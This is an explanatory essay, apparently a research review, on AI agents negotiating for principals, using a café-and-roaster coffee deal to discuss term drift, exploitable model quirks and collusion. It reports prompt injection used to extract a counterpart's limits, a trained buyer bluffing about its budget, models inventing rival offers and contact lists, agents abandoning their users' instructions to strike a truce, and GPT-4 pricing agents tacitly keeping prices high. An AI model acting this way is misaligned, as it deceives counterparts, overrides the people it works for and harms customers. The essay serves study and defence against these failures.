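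A qualification can also remain in the text but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a handoff in which the record still showed that a security approval was missing, but no longer required anyone to obtain it before sending the document. In the coffee deal, "requires next-day delivery" might become "has asked about next-day delivery". Someone searching the file for "next-day" would find it and might wrongly conclude that the requirement was still there.

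Agents sometimes add conditions too. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the summaries that agents write for themselves when a task becomes too long for their working memory. Between 1.2% and 2.4% contained a restriction that the earlier work didn't support, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. AI readers checked only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

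### Do fixed fields help?

The usual remedy for lost details is to replace free text with a form. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, ranks this among the most effective technical measures within a single organisation. If a form has an empty field for the departure airport, for example, a travel agent's software will ask instead of guessing.

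Ma and colleagues' results complicate this advice, because the form was the most common source of false approvals. The customer received a false statement in 12 of 30 runs when the database had four extra fields, and in 9 of 30 when it didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a completed approval field as evidence that someone has done the review. When they told agents to prefer the more cautious version of conflicting records, the number fell to 5 of 30, which could also be due to chance.

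A form works only if it lets the agents record the true answer. A field for the number of days would have settled what "prompt" meant, but a choice between "standard" and "express" would have replaced one ambiguous word with another. A form also needs an option for "not agreed", or an agent may fill the field with a guess.

Ma and colleagues also tested a stricter check before the email went out. With GPT-5.6 Sol in the workflow, 3 of 20 emails were still wrong. That model wasn't among the ten in the main experiment, so the result doesn't show how much the check helped. The remaining errors arose because no single record was treated as authoritative, and an old summary could overwrite a newer decision. The two sides in a negotiation could avoid this by keeping one current version of each term, linked to the messages in which they accepted it.

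### Wishes that the principal has withdrawn

Drift can also begin when a principal changes their mind. Software can catch a stale price limit, but an outdated preference can influence a deal without breaking any limit. Suppose the owner first says price matters more than speed, then loses the storeroom and asks for next-day delivery. The agent may add the new request to its list but keep conceding on delivery speed, because its plan still reflects the old priorities.

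*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test that measures such effects. It takes tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or querying a database, and spreads each request over a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The final request matches the original task, so the same grader can score both versions.

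Zhang and colleagues tested eight recent models on 125 tasks. The models got full marks on 58% to 64% of tasks when they received the final request in one message, and on 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. On a scale from 0 to 1, conversations with changes averaged 0.47, compared with 0.73 for conversations of the same length without changes.

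Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help either. One model scored 0.37 on average without help, and 0.35 and 0.39 with two systems that compress the history. A summary can contain both the old requirement and the new one, leaving the model to work out which applies.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, StateForge, keeps an explicit list of current requirements. After each message, a model removes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. This raised the score from 0.37 to 0.47. Supplying a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single clear request, so the old conversation continued to cause errors even when the model had the right list.

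It isn't clear that the list itself produced the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with simpler recaps that used as much computation, they couldn't detect a difference, so a regular recap may be enough. In another experiment, with agents using tools, partial scores were lower when the user had changed their mind, but repeating the complete final request at the end removed the difference. A service could do the same for the café by restating the owner's wishes to the agent just before it accepts an offer.

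### When the agents agree with each other

The agents can also come to share a meaning that neither principal has approved. Reid and colleagues call a broader version of this *shared-understanding drift*. Agents that work together adapt to one another, and their common vocabulary, habits and records gradually stop matching the facts or what their principals asked for. Each agent may reason correctly from the information it has, so there may be no single mistake to find.

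One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested the list existed. Other agents treated the file as proof. All four spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

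Reid and colleagues introduce the idea for agents within one organisation, but they expect the problem to continue when agents work across organisations. The coffee contract runs for a year, long enough for a habit to form. If the first delivery takes five days and the café's agent records it as on time, both agents may judge the second by that record. By the sixth month, their files would consistently show that "prompt" means within a week, and the owner might never have seen the entries.

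The original confusion over "prompt" is closer to what Reid and colleagues call *semantic divergence*, in which two organisations use the same word with different meanings from the start. They note that this can happen even in a form, where each side may understand a field labelled "deadline" differently. They recommend that organisations agree on definitions for words such as "delivery" before their agents deal with each other. That is practical for a company that buys from the same supplier every week, but less so for a café making a single contract.

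Agents don't always notice that they disagree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined records of agents working in groups and found 2,677 in which the group reached or finalised its answer in a flawed way. In 153 of these, the agents appeared to agree but had never resolved a conflict or a difference in interpretation.

### Measuring the difference

None of these studies measures term drift in contracts negotiated by two agents. Ma and colleagues studied agents working for the same company, and Zhang and colleagues studied one agent working for one user. Their failure rates could understate the rate in a negotiation, since the roaster's agent has no reason to protect the café's qualifications. They could also overstate it, because Ma and colleagues designed their workflow to expose failures. No published study appears to compare how two agents and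 their principals understand the same contract.

Such a study wouldn't be difficult to run. After two agents reach a deal, researchers would write concrete cases and ask each principal and agent separately how the contract applies to each case. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) uses a related method to find hidden disagreement in conversations. When participants seem to agree, a model asks them what they mean instead of whether they agree.

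The answers for the coffee contract might look like this, for an order placed on a Monday.

| The beans arrive | Café owner | Café's agent | Roaster's agent | Roaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday | On time | On time | On time | On time |
| On Thursday | Late | On time | On time | On time |
| The next Monday | Late | Late | On time | On time |
| The Wednesday after that | Late | Late | Late | Late |

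In this invented example, the two agents agree on three of the four cases and the principals on only two. A better interview might have prevented the problem in the Thursday case, which was between the owner and the café's agent. The problem in the next Monday case was between the two agents, who could have solved it by asking each other.

Researchers should ask their questions before any dispute, because once a delivery is late, each principal has a reason to prefer the reading of the contract that helps them. They should also let people answer that the contract doesn't settle the case, so that a guess isn't mistaken for an understanding. Models can answer the same question differently, so researchers should ask each agent several times, giving it the same information it had when it accepted the deal.

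The study would also need a comparison group. People who negotiate for themselves misunderstand each other too, so disagreement between principals wouldn't by itself show that the agents caused it. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of people to negotiate directly or through agents, then give both groups the same kinds of cases. If principals who used agents agreed on 70% of cases and people who negotiated directly agreed on 85%, the 15-point gap would be an estimate of how much disagreement delegation added.

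To find out where the meaning changed, researchers could give the cases to new readers who each see only one document, such as the interview, the instructions or the draft. If readers of the interview say that a Thursday delivery is late and readers of the instructions can't tell, the meaning was lost between the interview and the instructions.

### Reading the terms back as cases

The same questions could prevent drift as well as measure it. The software could show the owner a specific case instead of the phrase "prompt delivery": "You order on Monday and the beans arrive on Thursday. Under this contract, that is on time. Is that all right?" The owner would probably object immediately.

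*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests something similar for agreements that software enforces. For example, a contract for a trip might call for a plane ticket and a hotel room but fail to say that both must be for the same city and the same nights. An agent could show the parties a trip that meets every requirement but is impossible to use, since people may notice a bad trip more easily than a missing clause.

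This would be much less useful if the cases were poorly chosen. If the café's agent writes them, it may leave out the questions it failed to ask during the negotiation. One solution is to question both agents separately and show the principals the cases where the agents' answers differ. That would catch the disagreement about the next Monday but miss the one about Thursday, because both agents consider Thursday on time. The software should therefore also ask about a few terms that would be expensive to get wrong, even when the agents agree.

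Both principals must also see the same cases with the same answers. If each agent prepares its own list, the café may read that a Thursday delivery is late while the roaster reads that it is on time.

Greater clarity can also make it harder to reach a deal. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that people can sometimes cooperate because a shared term is vague, and that fixing its meaning can end the cooperation. If the roaster can't deliver more than once a week, asking about Thursday could reopen the price negotiation or end it. That is probably better than finding out when the café has no coffee. But the principals may reasonably prefer to leave open what happens in a very unlikely event, such as a port strike.

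A more basic objection is that people seldom read contracts anyway. If the owner would have signed the roaster's standard terms without reading them, an agent that settles on a vague phrase may not have made things worse. This is a fair point about many small purchases. But a company that writes its own standard terms applies the same wording to many customers and at least knows what it meant, whereas when two agents write the terms, there may be nobody who knows what they were meant to say.

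The objection is stronger against the remedy, because someone who doesn't read a contract may not read ten cases either, and may press "approve" just to dismiss them. Even a careful approval step doesn't show that both sides understand the terms in the same way. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral model talks confidentially to both sides and proposes a binding replacement for their deal, which takes effect only if both accept. Their acceptance shows only that both want the new terms.

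A better design would ask the owner for an answer before revealing what the contract provides. For example, it could ask, "You order on Monday and the beans arrive on Thursday. Is that on time or late?" Answering takes a few seconds, and the software can compare the owner's answer with the roaster's. Someone who clicks at random will still sometimes match the other side, but two or three questions about the most important terms would catch many misunderstandings that an "approve" button can't. To test this, researchers could give some principals a normal summary and others a few questions, then see which group better predicts how the contract applies to new cases. The cases should be new because people might remember the answers to the old ones without understanding the term any better.

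## How can one agent exploit the other model's habits?

In some negotiations, one side gains because its agent exploits the other model's habits, whereas neither the café nor the roaster would gain from misunderstanding "prompt delivery".

Some of this is ordinary negotiating skill. The roaster's agent asks a few questions, learns that the café has almost no storage space, and offers weekly deliveries in return for $16.75 per kg. The café pays more but gets something it wants, and the same approach would work on a human buyer.

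Other gains come from a *quirk*, a stable habit of a model that a counterpart can predict and use. Suppose the café's model usually settles close to the first price anyone names. A roaster who knows this has its agent open at $24, and the two agents agree on $17.80. Nobody has lied, but the café pays more than it otherwise would and gets nothing extra in return.

The roaster's agent might also deceive the café's agent by inventing a hotel's offer of $17.75 for the same beans. Or it might tamper with the café's agent by sending text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its owner, causing it to reveal the $18 limit.

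There is no sharp line between negotiating skill and exploiting a quirk, because opening prices influence people too. But a seller who discovers one human buyer's weakness can use it only on that buyer. If thousands of cafés use the same model, the roaster may be able to use the same weakness against all of them, and can practise beforehand by paying for access to that model.

### The pull of the first offer

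The car-haggling study *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested whether agents can use what they know about the other side. A buyer and a seller, both played by the open model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms, including the price, the interior and the warranty. The researchers gave neither agent, one agent, or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. They scored each agent's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

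When only the seller had the list of what the buyer cares about, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. This is surprising, because a seller with that list should be able to charge more for those things. The buyer's gain is too large to be chance, though the seller's loss might be. When only the buyer had the list, hardly anything changed.

The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the information. Halfway through, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy. But sellers tended to move towards whatever they believed the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options for a feature such as the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got nearly the same price as those who didn't.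 The researchers then required both agents to write down a concession and a demand before every offer, but this didn't make the deals more efficient.

In the 123 deals for a sedan, the final price had little to do with how much either agent cared about price and followed the first price proposed much more closely. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so this doesn't prove that a seller could have got more by opening higher, but it is what one would expect if the models adjusted from the first number they saw.

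Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found that different models have different bargaining habits. Their agents negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the median price was $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus.

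Shah and colleagues then told the agents either that one side had good alternatives and plenty of time or that it had poor alternatives and a deadline. When the prompt included information about the local market, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in both cases. A buyer who knew that a seller was using GPT-4o-mini would have good reason to hold out for the minimum.

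Other habits were less dependable. With a strong buyer, o4-mini's median price was $235,000 when the prompt included market information and $225,000 when it didn't. Someone who had studied o4-mini under one prompt could have mispredicted its price under the other by the entire surplus. These models are also small and old, and each bargained only with a copy of itself.

First offers can also decide who gets the business. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with the agents of competing businesses. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave a fast response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. In such a market, a roaster would gain more from replying faster than from improving its coffee. A café that is in no hurry can counter this by having its software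 hold all proposals until a deadline, then show them to the model together, in random order and more than once.

### Some models give way to almost anyone

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the café's choice of its own model may matter more than how persuasive its counterparts are. The finding comes from 1,049 games among fifteen agents. In each game, a "holder" had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, though it could give some away if that seemed reasonable. A "requester" tried to raise money for a cause, without threats or lies. Every agent played every other in both roles.

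The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the requester's for 2%. Most of the rest was variation between repeated games with the same two agents. Three holders never lost a game and gave away almost nothing, while two models that the researchers had trained were unusually easy to persuade. Without those five, the holder's identity accounted for 22% of the variation and the requester's for 4%.

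These percentages depend on who took part. Fifteen requesters of similar ability would show a small effect even if persuasion mattered a great deal, so Sadab and colleagues also changed the requests. Requesters appealed for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in a crisis in the other half. The messages changed a lot, but requesters raised 19.8% of the money when appealing for one person and 22% when appealing for a group. That rules out a large difference between these two appeals, but wording could still matter in other cases, and a requester allowed to lie might have done much better.

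Most holders either gave nothing or gave in early. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% when the first gift was over $50. The agents that most often refused the first request tended to lose the least overall. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused only 27% of opening requests but lost just 10.8% of its money because its gifts were small.

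Sadab and colleagues then showed that ordinary training can remove the habit of refusing. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone. Companies might use similar data to build a sales or fundraising assistant. Hardly any of the conversations contained a refusal. As a holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% afterwards. Its chance of conceding something on the first turn rose from 14% to 71%. They did not train a comparison model on persuasion data that included refusals, so the lack of refusals is a likely but unproven cause of the change.

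Training in the other direction worked too. The researchers trained one copy of a different small model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 turns in which two strong holders had kept all their money, and another copy on the messages of successful requesters. The table shows how much of the money changed hands when these copies and the original model played each other.

| | Original holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
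| Original requester | 90.6% | 0% |
| Trained requester | 99% | 2.1% |

The original holder was already losing 90.6%, so a better requester could gain at most 9.4 more points. The second column is more informative because the trained requester got almost nothing from a holder that had learned to refuse.

A café can't simply copy this, because the game rewards holders for refusing, while a good buyer has to refuse $19 and accept $16. Still, the experiment suggests that if a roaster trains its sales agent to be persuasive, the agent may also become much easier to talk into a discount.

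### Warmth, dominance and tampering in the MIT competition

Vaccaro and colleagues ran an online competition in February 2025 that let people discover which tactics work on models. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their 451 agents completed 180,098 negotiations. Participants first tested their prompts on the sale of a used lamp and saw how their agents did in a second negotiation, about a table. They then revised the prompts for a final round that included the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Each agent negotiated with every other agent twice.

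The chair sale was only about price. In the rental and job negotiations, the two sides could also create value by trading one issue for another. The organisers scored agents on how much they gained for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, how satisfied the counterpart was, and how few turns they needed.

GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. An agent could be both warm and dominant. Warm agents gained more for themselves on average, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents also gained more than submissive ones in negotiations over price alone.

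Warm agents succeeded because they reached deals more often, even though they earned fewer points than colder agents in the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal. Suppose that a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and gains $1,100 from each deal, while a cold one reaches a deal in 75% and gains $1,200. The warm agent averages $990 per negotiation and the cold one $900. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations ended without one.

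The advice depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the competition, a failed negotiation was simply lost. A café with three other roasters to call loses little when one roaster walks away, and might reasonably prefer a firmer agent. In Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, also warns that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

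Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The transcripts offer some evidence that warmth itself helped. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more and used more positive language, all of which were associated with more deals. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

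The competition also produced tactics that would make little sense against a person. One of the agents that gained most for itself used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that got counterparts to reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then pressed them whenever they proposed something worse. Prompt injection can work because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the counterpart's messages as text, and may fail to keep them apart. A human negotiator would probably see that such instructions were out of place.

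That agent didn't win, because the rules also counted the counterpart's satisfaction, and it ranked near the bottom on that measure. Outside a competition, nobody awards points for satisfaction. The dissatisfied party is a model, and the person it represents may see only a completed deal. The agents in the competition also met as strangers each time, so none of them could refuse to deal with a counterpart that had tricked it before.

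According to Walsh, the overall winner used a more respectable method. Its prompt made it prepare at length before each negotiation by privately working out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues, and its counterparts' satisfaction was the second highest in the competition. This is skilled bargaining, since careful preparation helps people too, although few people would prepare so thoroughly for every small sale, such as that of a used chair.

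### Does training remove quirks or teach models to use them?

The best evidence on training comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy 802 products from an untrained copy of itself. Software prevented the seller from going below its cost, so that the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes. The score for a deal at price *P*, with the buyer's budget *B* and the seller's cost *C*, was

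(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

For the café, a price of $16.50 would score (18 − 16.50) / 4 = 0.375. An offer over budget ended the negotiation with a score of −1, so if the roaster's cost were $19, buying at $19 would score −1 and walking away would score 0. Bergemann and colleagues' scoring had no such penalty.

At first, the buyer learned to make lower and lower opening offers. By about the twelfth round of training, these offers were so low that sellers walked away and deals became rare. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and more deals closed. From the thirtieth round on, it lowered them again but kept the seller talking for longer, and it still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

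Before training, the buyer model had several habits that a seller could exploit. It opened close to its budget and sometimes went over it. In one negotiation with a budget of $56, it opened at $50 and jumped to $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60. Training removed these habits. On 128 new products, the buyer's average score rose from about zero to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, and the trained buyer went over budget in 0.1% of cases.

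It also scored higher than GPT-5.4 when the seller begged (0.70 versus 0.38) and when the seller was insulting (0.50 versus 0.13). Almost no buyer gained anything from a seller that refused to make concessions.

It is harder to tell whether the buyer had become a better negotiator or had only learned the habits of the model it trained against. Liu and colleagues tested the buyer against a seller it had not trained with, GPT-5.4, and report a score of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 bought from itself. They also give 0.41 as the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. Both figures can't be right if a quarter of the negotiations ended without a deal, as the paper also reports. If 0.41 is only the share in completed deals, the score would be about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's 0.18.

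GPT-5.4's score as a buyer fell by more than half when it faced the tougher seller, and the trained model's score fell by roughly the same proportion, so there is no sign that the trained model had depended on one seller's peculiarities. But different models may share a quirk, such as being drawn to the opening price, and the trained buyer's very low openings would exploit it in all of them. Testing the buyer against a seller that follows a fixed formula and ignores both words and opening offers would help show whether the buyer relies on such a quirk. If it lost most of its advantage against that seller, much of its skill would consist of exploiting other models' habits.

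The training that removed the buyer's weaknesses also rewarded it for bluffing. In the negotiation with a budget of $56, the trained buyer opened at $10 and later offered $30, telling the seller, "I can go no higher," although it had another $26 available. The seller agreed. The score was based on the price and the budget, so a buyer that got a lower price by misstating its limit scored higher than one that told the truth.

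### Protecting the café's agent

One defence is to keep binding offers out of the conversation. Liu and colleagues did this with a separate field for offers and acceptances, much like the separate commands in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. A persuasive message then can't create an obligation by itself, and software can check the price in the field against the mandate.

But the dialogue can still influence what the model puts in a separate field. Removing the dialogue wouldn't solve the problem either. Shah and colleagues repeated their house negotiations with offers alone, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini again settled at the seller's minimum. If the quirk concerns numbers, it may be safer to let a simple formula choose the café's offers and have the model explain them. The roaster's $24 opening offer won't affect a formula that depends only on the time left.

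To guard against prompt injection, an agent should treat everything its counterpart writes as untrusted. Labelling the text as untrusted helps, but the model may still follow instructions in it. A stronger design uses one model to read the roaster's messages and another, which knows the café's limit, to decide what to offer. The first model fills in a form with the price, the quantity, the delivery time and any claims the roaster has made, and the second works from that form. Injected text might still corrupt the form, but the first model can't reveal the limit because it doesn't know it.

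This protection can make term drift worse, because a form with room only for "prompt" would drop any hint about the roaster's schedule. The software could save the full message for the owner to read, since people are much less likely than a model to obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's note.

The café can also test its agent before using it. Sadab and colleagues suggest making a single request and seeing whether the agent gives anything away. They could rank agents almost as well from first-turn refusals in twenty games as in forty. Testing how well an agent persuades others is no substitute, because skill as a requester had no clear relation to skill as a holder. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder.

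The tester should use varied opponents, which might include a copy of the café's own model, a program that concedes by formula, a seller that begs, one that invents facts and one that sends harmless test injections. To measure how much the opening price affects the final price, the tester could run the same negotiation many times and change only the opening price. If opening at $24 instead of $17 raises the average final price from $16.20 to $17.25, each extra dollar in the opening adds an average of 15 cents to what the café pays. The tests need repeating whenever the provider updates the model, since an update may remove one quirk and introduce another.

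### Where fair dealing ends

An agent that conceals its limit is doing its job. One that says "I can't pay more than $16" when its limit is $18 is lying, but people expect this kind of lie in haggling and usually discount it. Inventing an offer from another roaster is more serious because it misstates a fact that the other side might rely on and can't easily check. Tampering is worse still because it bypasses the other agent's judgment instead of trying to influence it, and the customs of haggling don't allow for that.

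Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented rival offers in 7% of its negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. With 100 negotiations per model, the gap between o4-mini and people could be due to chance. The models used the tactic more often when they had no information about the market, perhaps because they had fewer true arguments.

Companies that build agents have to decide how far to let them exploit another model's habits. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), summarising a report in the Financial Times, says that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. Anthropic declined to comment. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the company is studying norms for negotiations between models, including how wary an agent should be of the other side. It wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid.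 A buyer's agent will overpay if it treats every rival offer the seller mentions as real, but it will sometimes lose the deal if it dismisses them all.

Colliander describes the problem as being loyal to a client without mistreating the other party. Loyalty doesn't require the café's agent to make sure the roaster earns a decent profit. Some of the cooperative agents in Anthropic's book market looked after the other side in this way, and their own principals got worse books as a result. A narrower duty not to deceive would let the café's agent bargain as hard as the café's owner likes.

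Software could enforce part of that duty. For example, it could let the café's agent mention a competing quote only if the owner had supplied one, with the document attached. That would prevent most invented offers with little burden on an honest principal. Bluffing about one's own limit is harder to ban, because a café whose agent never bluffs may get a worse deal from a roaster whose agent does. That risk is much smaller if the roaster's agent must follow the same rule.

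## Can the agents collude against their principals or against outsiders?

Agents can do harm by cooperating as well as by exploiting each other. *Collusion* is coordination between agents that harms a principal who did not authorise it, or outsiders such as customers. The café could suffer if its own agent agreed to bargain less hard with the roaster's agent, or if the agents of rival roasters worked together to keep the price of coffee high.

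Some conduct only looks like collusion. If both agents tend to favor reaching a deal, they may settle early on terms that are bad for one principal, but each would have done the same with any other counterpart.

| What happens | Coffee example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Side deal: opposing agents favour each other at a principal's expense | The café's agent pays $17 to a copy of itself and $16 to anyone else who makes the same offers | Change only who the agent thinks it is dealing with, then ask whether the owner, knowing everything, would reject the result |
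| Price coordination: rival sellers' agents keep prices high | Two roasters that would compete down to $14.50 both stay at $17.50 | Compare the price with the competitive level, then have one seller undercut and see whether the others retaliate |
| Shared bias: agents have the same habit but don't coordinate | The café's agent pays $17 to everyone | Swap the counterpart for another model or a fixed program and see whether the habit persists |

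None of these tests measures what a model intended. Reid and colleagues likewise use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects. Researchers disagree about what else the word requires. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) adopts a definition that requires an agreement, which can be tacit. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites one based only on what each party ends up with. A shared bias could count as collusion under the second definition but not the first. The distinction matters because a café can fix its own agent's bias, but may need the other side's help to stop coordination.

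### A bad deal is not proof of a side deal

An uneven split of the surplus doesn't show that the agents colluded. In the supply-chain simulation described earlier, Qwen3-Max conceded most of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself, but it was also a weak supplier against other companies' models. A shared bias is therefore a more likely explanation than the supplier doing its copy a favour at its own principal's expense.

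In *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget during a rental negotiation. This was a failure of loyalty, but it would suggest a side deal with the other side only if the model kept the budget secret from other counterparts.

A researcher could test the café's agent by replaying the same offers many times, telling the agent in some runs that they come from a copy of itself and in others from a different model. The researcher should also have another program reword the messages, since a model might recognise its own style without being told. If the agent pays a dollar more per kg to copies, that preference costs the café $600 a year.

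The owner might still approve, because two copies that trust each other might skip the bluffing and settle on next-day delivery, which could be worth more than $600 to a café with no storeroom. The test therefore also covers what an informed principal would reject.

### How a bribe works

Economists call a private bargain between people who work for someone else a *side contract*. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied side contracts in an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor inspects a sample of the worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. Without secret payments, the principal can get an honest report cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie. The principal can then pay the worker according to the report.

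Secret payments ruin this arrangement. If a bad report would cost the worker $100, the worker can pay the supervisor $40 for a good one, and both are better off. In Tirole's example, the principal has no other information about quality, so the supervisor isn't worth hiring.

Suppose the café employs a human buyer who could get a price of $16 but reports that $17.50 was the best available. The café pays an extra $900 over the year. The roaster can give the buyer $300 of that and keep $600. If the café pays the buyer a bonus of 10% of any savings, the false report costs the buyer $90, and any bribe between $90 and $900 still benefits both colluders. A larger bonus narrows that range but eliminates it only when the buyer keeps the entire saving.

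Tirole describes that case as an exception. A supervisor who doesn't mind risk can take all the gains and losses and give the principal a fixed income, which leaves nothing to collude over. For the café, this would mean buying from a middleman at a fixed price, which it would still have to negotiate.

The colluders also have to trust each other, because neither can go to court over an unpaid bribe. Tirole argues that long relationships make such bargains easier to enforce. He suggests this is one reason organisations use consulting firms and governments move civil servants between posts. The risk of collusion also helps explain why organisations restrict their middle levels with impersonal rules, since a manager who can't depart from the rules has little to offer in return for a bribe.

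### Can anyone bribe a language model?

A model can't spend $300, but the roaster could pay the company that supplies the café's agent to make the agent more generous. Tirole's analysis would then apply to the supplier as it does to the human buyer. A supplier that is paid for each completed deal has a milder conflict of interest, because it gains from any deal, whatever the price.

Two agents could also trade things that their instructions or training lead them to pursue. If both prompts stress reaching an agreement, each agent can help the other meet that goal by accepting. This trade requires no payment or trust, but two agents with a shared bias would act the same way, so only the swap test can distinguish the trade from shared bias.

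Returning a favour later requires memory. An agent can reward the roaster's agent for last month's concession if it keeps notes on its suppliers, but not if it starts every negotiation afresh. Clearing the notes would make such a bargain harder to sustain, but the agent would also forget that the roaster's last three deliveries were late.

Copies of one model might collude even without memory of past deals. If a model concedes as a buyer whenever the seller is a copy of itself, it loses when buying and gains when selling, and the two may balance across thousands of deals. But a café that only buys would take the losses without the gains. The copies wouldn't need to promise each other anything, since each could expect the other to behave as it does. One vendor's model can easily end up on both sides, as Claude did in every deal in Anthropic's office market.

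There is good evidence that copies of a model behave alike, but less evidence that this helps them cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat, the agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

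Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to a side deal. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Agents based on older models often locked one another out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions and let the winner have the software.

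This shows that agents can make a bargain that overrides what their principals asked for. It is weak evidence of favouritism towards copies of themselves, because the agents never faced a different model. At least one agent also looked for a contest that would seem neutral but favour its own language, so it was still working for its principal. The principals might have preferred a truce to hours of sabotage, but they would probably have wanted a say in who gave way.

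### High prices without a word

The evidence for price coordination is much stronger. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, both agents chose a price at the same time, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They could consult the last 100 rounds and their own notes. They didn't know how demand worked and could communicate only through prices.

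The products were similar but not identical, so a firm that charged slightly more kept some of its customers. For a product that cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47. At that price, neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged $1.92.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. One included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the undercutting prompt and were higher still with the profitability prompt, which brought profits close to a monopolist's.

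The agents' notes suggest one reason. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether what the agents wrote affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about four cents on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may be unrelated to what it does.

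The agents retaliated only mildly. When a rival's price was ten cents lower, agents with the profitability prompt set their next price about one cent lower, and agents with the undercutting prompt barely reacted. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but a one-cent response wouldn't deter a seller that understood the market. The agents seem to have avoided a price war more than such weak retaliation warranted.

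When the agents were told to prefer earlier profits to later ones, their notes mentioned price wars more often, even though that instruction should have made them fear price wars less. The average price stayed at about $1.69.

Buyers' agents can hold prices down in the same way. In auctions with two bidders, agents whose prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below the item's value, at the seller's expense.

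### Do newer models do the same?

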